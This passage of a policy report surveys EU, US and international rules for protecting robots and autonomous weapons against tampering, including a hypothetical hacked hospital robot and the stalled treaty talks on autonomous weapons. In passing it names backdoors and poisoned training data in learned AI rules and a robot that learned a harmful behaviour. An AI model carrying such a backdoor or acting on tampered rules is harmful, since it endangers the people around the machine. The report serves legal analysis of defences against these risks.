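Under the heading "Protection against corruption", manufacturers must identify the software and data that keep the machine safe and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. This duty covers an engineer's typing error as well as rule substitution and random rule injection. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running, and it must collect evidence of every change to its software or configuration, legitimate or not.

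Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Manufacturers have to prevent any change to settings or rules that could create a hazard, whether the rules came from an operator or the machine itself. This includes changes during a learning phase, so the duty seems to cover Colledanchise's care robot, which learned a harmful way of lifting patients from a nurse. A machine whose behaviour evolves must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

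The machine must keep a log of interventions and of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload. If its behaviour evolves, it must also keep data on its safety-related decisions for a year. The regulation does not explicitly require these logs to be tamper-proof.

The words "adequately" and "reasonably foreseeable" leave room for argument. An attack through a settings page without a password is clearly foreseeable by now, but an operation on the scale of Stuxnet may not be. The European standard EN 50742 offers one way to meet the requirements, and the consultancy IBF Solutions describes it as the first framework for protecting machines against safety-related manipulation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised in May that manufacturers could not just wait for harmonised standards, which create a legal presumption of compliance. Until these appear, manufacturers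 have to assess risks using current technical standards and should also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

The regulation excludes weapons, machines specially designed for military or police purposes, cars, most aircraft and many household appliances. The window-cleaning robot that accepted unsigned firmware is probably one of the excluded household appliances. Shops may continue to sell machines that were lawfully on the market before 20 January 2027.

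The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements. Broadly, robot makers and the companies that install the robots must assess whether unauthorised access could create a hazard and, if so, guard against it. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it compulsory. It was written for factory robots, so it would do little to protect a hospital delivery robot.

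### The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most products with software that connect to a network or another device, including many household robots outside the Machinery Regulation. It exempts products made exclusively for defence or national security. Manufacturers must sell products in a secure default configuration and without known exploitable flaws. The products must control access and protect programs, commands and settings against changes the user has not authorised.

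The duty to protect settings does not depend on physical danger. The Derby researchers endangered nobody when they made a social robot answer in French, so the Machinery Regulation would probably not have applied, but the unprotected setting would itself be a fault under the Cyber Resilience Act.

The manufacturer must keep fixing flaws after the sale for a support period, normally at least five years, and give researchers a way to report them. One exoskeleton maker told Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports. It could hardly give that answer about a product it put on the EU market after 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns someone is actively exploiting a flaw must also warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more detail within 72. This duty applies even to products sold before that date, but a flaw that only researchers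 have found does not trigger it.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the attacks on learned rules. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. This list describes the backdoors of Huang, Chen and colleagues quite well.

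For most robots, however, Article 15 will now apply only indirectly. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the products that must meet the article's requirements directly. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, explains that the aim was to avoid overlapping rules. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Until those apply, robot makers have only the general duty to prevent corruption, which does not mention poisoned data or models. Article 15 will still apply directly to some other products, such as certain medical devices with AI safety components.

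The following dates combine the 2026 amendments with the Cyber Resilience Act's original timetable.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products placed on the market after that date |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure |
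| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in products, and the latest date for the matching machinery requirements |

### An open settings page on a hospital robot

Suppose a hospital delivery robot goes on sale in the EU in January 2028, and anyone on the hospital's network can open its settings page without a login. An intruder raises the robot's speed limit from 1 to 4 metres per second, and it breaks a visitor's leg. The main legal duties in this case are as follows.

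| Party | Before the accident | After the attack comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Identify the speed limit as critical to safety, protect it and record changes | Warn the authorities within 24 hours and supply a fix |
| Importer or distributor | Check that the robot carries the required marking and documents | Stop supplying the robot and help with any recall |
| Hospital | Follow the instructions and protect staff and visitors | Take the robot out of service until it is safe |
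| National authority | Monitor products on the market | Demand corrective action and, if necessary, order a recall |

The visitor's simplest claim would be against the manufacturer. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. Software counts as a product, and a court must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether the robot was defective. If the visitor shows that the robot failed a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes it was defective. The manufacturer cannot reduce the visitor's compensation by pointing out that a criminal changed the setting.

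The visitor would still have to show that the defect caused the injury. The robot's log could help, although the Machinery Regulation reserves it for authorities that check compliance. Under the liability directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible.

The hospital might also be liable under national negligence law, for instance if it had ignored a warning or failed to install an update. The intruder would be liable too, but the visitor might never learn who the intruder was.

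If the hospital's own technician had raised the limit to speed up deliveries, the hospital could take on a manufacturer's responsibilities. This can happen after a "substantial modification", which includes a digital change, unforeseen by the manufacturer, that makes the machine more dangerous and requires new protective measures. The hospital could argue that the manufacturer must have foreseen the change because its settings page offered 4 metres per second.

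The visitor would have a harder case if the intruder had stolen the manufacturer's signing key. If the manufacturer had guarded the key well, a court might find that the robot was as safe as the public was entitled to expect. The visitor would then have to claim against the intruder or the hospital. No court has yet applied these new rules to a hacked robot, so the outcome of such cases is uncertain.

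### American policy on autonomous weapons

In the United States, the main policy on the subject is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). One of its purposes is to "minimize the probability and consequences" of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, in which a weapon damages people or objects that its operators did not mean to attack.

The directive counts tampering as a cause of failure. Its list of causes, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys, so the directive treats rule tampering and sensor deception as parts of the same problem.

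The 2023 edition also requires appropriate safety features, "anti-tamper mechanisms" and cybersecurity. How strong these protections must be depends on what could happen if the weapon attacked the wrong target or if unauthorised parties interfered with its operation. The first edition, from 2012, referred instead to unauthorised parties gaining control of the weapon. "Interference" describes rule tampering better, because an intruder who replaces a target profile before launch may never control the weapon in flight.

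The directive is binding within the department, which can use contracts to impose the directive's requirements on suppliers. But the department can rewrite it, and it gives injured civilians no right to compensation. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons.

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. In July, Just Security described the update as pending and urged the department to tighten its definitions, because officials and analysts often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new edition seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 wording apparently still applies.

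MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. If someone later found a backdoor in a coding model, these records could help identify the weapons whose software it had helped write.

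An April revision moved the department's targeting doctrine towards less direct human control. The new passage describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor it, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The passage does not authorise any particular weapon, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The anti-tamper requirements would matter more if the department built such systems, because supervisors usually detect a changed rule only after the first wrong action.

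### The 2019 principles and the 2026 conference

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019, its member states adopted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one principle, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, "appropriate non-physical safeguards (including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing)", and the risk of terrorists obtaining the weapons. Most rule tampering would count as hacking, and data spoofing is a form of sensor deception.

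The principles are not legally binding, and this one is weak even as guidance, because a state could consider hacking, decide to do nothing about it and still claim to have followed the principle.

A group of government experts has since worked on a more detailed text. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the group agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the convention's Seventh Review Conference, but left open whether it would be binding. Until states adopt an instrument, those elements create no duty to protect weapons from hackers.

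The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

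The convention's voting rules largely explain the result. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that seven, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so one objection can block a new measure. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough.

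### Whether existing law is enough

Both sides accept that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The United States and Russia have long argued that these rules are adequate if states apply them properly. General rules do not go out of date when the technology changes. The duty to take precautions could also be read as requiring a commander to check, where feasible, that a weapon still carries its approved rules.

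The Red Cross replies that users may be unable to predict or limit what an autonomous weapon will do, which makes these duties hard to fulfil. The UN human rights office adds that it may be unclear who is accountable.

Tampering makes accountability harder to establish. Suppose an intruder replaces a drone's target profile so that it attacks ambulances. The attack would be unlawful if the intruder acted for a party to the war. But the commander who launched the drone may have broken no law if the change was undetectable, and the intruder may never be identified. Many states also review the legality of new weapons before using them, but they examine the approved design and cannot account for a secret change made later.

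The critics have the stronger case on this problem. Existing law protects the ambulance but does not specify how well a state must protect the rules that keep the drone from attacking it. A state could argue that a signature check was not feasible, and there is no agreed minimum standard to compare its weapon with. The EU's rules for civilian machines show that governments can set such duties without prescribing a particular technology, although military secrecy would make it much harder for outsiders to check compliance.

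A treaty might not fill this gap, because most of the debate is about which weapons to ban. The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A weapon designed to attack only tanks could remain legal under such a treaty, but an intruder could make it attack people by replacing its target profile. To address that risk, the treaty would also need a duty to protect the rules of permitted weapons from tampering.

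Negotiators would first have to agree which weapons the treaty covers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums still have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. A duty to prevent tampering could avoid part of that dispute if it applied to every weapon whose targeting depends on software, whether or not a person approves each shot. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had a human in the loop, and its crew would have relied just as much on the software if someone had altered it.
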